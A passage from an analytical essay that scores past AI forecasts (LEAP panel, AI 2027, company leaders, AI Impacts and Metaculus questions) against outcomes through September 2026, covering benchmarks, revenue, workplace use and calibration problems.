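He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he chose a forecast between the faster and slower rates. He also hadn't appreciated that on a steadily rising curve a jump from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%. The same idea gives a rough check on the FrontierMath result. A score of 2% means odds of 1 to 49, and 40% means odds of 2 to 3, so the odds grew 33-fold during 2025. Nine more months at that rate would have given about 90%, close to the real figure. But if the year starts from o3's 24%, which came a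 few weeks later, the odds only doubled, and the same calculation gives 54%, which is far too low.

The LEAP panel's miss on the time horizon is less clear-cut, because its 3.4-hour forecast was for December and might have been roughly right if progress had stopped in May. The panel's later dates look worse. Its median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, and its median superforecaster expected it by 2028. Eight hours is only 1.4 doublings from 3 hours 6 minutes, which would take less than six months at the recent pace METR measured.

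Small samples explain some of the apparent surprises. In Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025. A reader pointed out that this was 5 of 15 problems, and that earlier models had together already solved 3. The question also counts the best score on any set of problems, so luck can only raise the answer. Todd's figure of 53% suggests that luck was not the main reason for the miss.

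That excuse doesn't apply to mathematics. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey thought AI was 27 years from solving a Millennium-type problem. That points to about 2050, so the forecast date had moved slightly later by December 2024, less than two years before OpenAI's system solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

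The LEAP panel came closer. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that in August and September 2025 the panel's median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Many of the doubters pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. That rate, 4% a year, implies a chance of about 9% by the end of 2027 without any help from AI, barely below the experts' 10%. Todd himself gave a 7% chance by December 2027. Cotra thought AI would probably still be unable, at the end of 2026, to write a paper from scratch that a top mathematics journal would publish.

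### *AI 2027* and the company leaders

The AI Futures Project grades *AI 2027* by how fast events have moved compared with the scenario, so a pace of 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario appeared in April 2025. In the scenario, valuations reached $500 billion that June, but OpenAI's took until about October. The increase took about six months instead of two, which is a pace of roughly a third.

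In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo put the overall pace at about 65%. They averaged by category because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power and would otherwise have dominated the result. Averaging the predictions individually gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. In July they raised their estimate to about 75%, and in August they gave a range of 70% to 90%.

Stretching the scenario's calendar by each pace gives the following dates for its final year, in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence:

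| Pace | Coding fully automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the scenario) | January 2027 | December 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |

Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so for a pace of 65% they moved the whole sequence later, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The November update on Anthropic's acceleration then moved their dates earlier.

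AI 2027 erred in both directions. It forecast a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. It forecast that the leading company would have annualised revenue of $18 billion at the end of 2025 and $38 billion in September 2026. OpenAI had about $20 billion, and Anthropic later had about $65 billion. Progress on coding time horizons was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of its April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on its published curve, which contained an error.

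Company leaders also mostly forecast dates that were too early. Todd thinks they were only a little too optimistic, and that anyone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well. But AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists one hit and four misses among the five forecasts it has settled. The misses include Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's forecast that agents would join the workforce that year.

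These verdicts differ partly because a forecast counts as wrong in the ledger whether it is a month or a decade late. The ledger lists Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code as a miss. But in January 2026 the head of Anthropic's coding tool said that AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). The forecast was therefore at most slightly late for Anthropic's programmers, although it failed for programmers worldwide. In the same month, Amodei said that AI was six to 12 months from doing most software engineering from start to finish. Under Todd's rule of thumb, that could mean any time from July 2026 to January 2029.

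### Capability dates and deployment dates

If forecasters leave out the steps between a working model and its use, their dates for capabilities should be more accurate than their dates for deployment, and the deployment dates should be too early. Driverless cars and two climate technologies in the 2022 tournament fit that pattern. Superforecasters expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was.

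Observer reports that agent-driven web browsers from OpenAI and Perplexity struggled to find users and that a trial with Walmart of shopping inside ChatGPT disappointed, while coding agents improved enormously. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the forecaster compares AI to a battery that charges faster than it discharges, because AI gains abilities faster than people put them to use.

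Two sets of forecasts underestimated AI companies' revenue. The AI Digest's respondents, who were more bullish than almost anyone, predicted about half of the 2025 total. The survey had given them an out-of-date starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that even tripling the correct one, $6.4 billion, would have given only $19.2 billion. Superforecasters then expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Of all his forecasts, Todd thinks only the one for the leading companies' revenue, $225 billion, may turn out too high.

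Workplace use also grew faster than expected, though by a smaller margin. Most LEAP panellists thought AI would assist with 4% of work tasks at the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. For a later date, the median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) expected AI to assist with 18% of American work hours, about four times the level at the time. If that forecast is for 2030, like the panel's others in the same passage, it implies growth of about 32% a year. In the survey behind Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, the share of work hours that AI saves rose from 1.62% in early 2025 to 2.16% in early 2026, an increase of 33%. Hours saved are a different quantity from hours assisted, but their share grew at almost exactly the rate the experts expected for hours assisted.

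Revenue and use are poor substitutes for each other. The three companies' revenue grew 4.8-fold during 2025, while the share of hours saved grew by about 25% between the first and last quarters. Some of the revenue comes from outside the United States, and much of the rest probably comes from a small number of very heavy users, such as programmers. A forecaster could therefore greatly underestimate revenue but be roughly right about how widely people use AI. Todd adds that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment yet.

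Most groups' forecast dates for AI capabilities have proved too late since 2025, except those of company leaders and the *AI 2027* team. Forecast deployment dates have been too early for physical systems and some consumer products, but too late for paid use of language models. A fair comparison would need forecasts of both dates for the same system, and hardly anyone has made them.

The resolved forecasts are also a biased sample. Reviewers score benchmarks because the results are easy to check, and the Ledger deliberately covers "the loudest public predictions". The Millennium problem stands out partly because it is the task AI solved. AI Impacts asked about 39 tasks in 2023, and even if the respondents were calibrated, AI should achieve about four of them before the date they gave a 10% chance. The tasks that are running late are less visible because many of their dates have not come due.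 *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades the eight main predictions of an essay that forecast AGI by 2027, and four have no verdict yet.

Forecasts without stated probabilities can't be used to test calibration, even after they are graded. The annual State of AI Report has made 69 predictions since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Because the report gave no probabilities, its 48% hit rate could be excellent or poor, depending on whether the predictions were long shots or near-certainties.

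The period is also short, so the result depends on when it ends. Benchmark forecasts looked about right at the end of 2025 but far too low by September 2026. Good short-range scores also don't show whose long-range dates are best. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 did slightly worse on benchmarks than people who expected it later, but the difference could easily be chance. The 2022 tournament likewise found no link between short-range accuracy and beliefs about long-range risks.

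One open question is close to a paired test. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires an AI to work independently and its proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. Its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035 and a 26.5% chance of resolution before 2030. The capability arrived in September 2026, but the question can't resolve until a journal publishes a qualifying proof, and the prize rules require at least two years after publication before any award.
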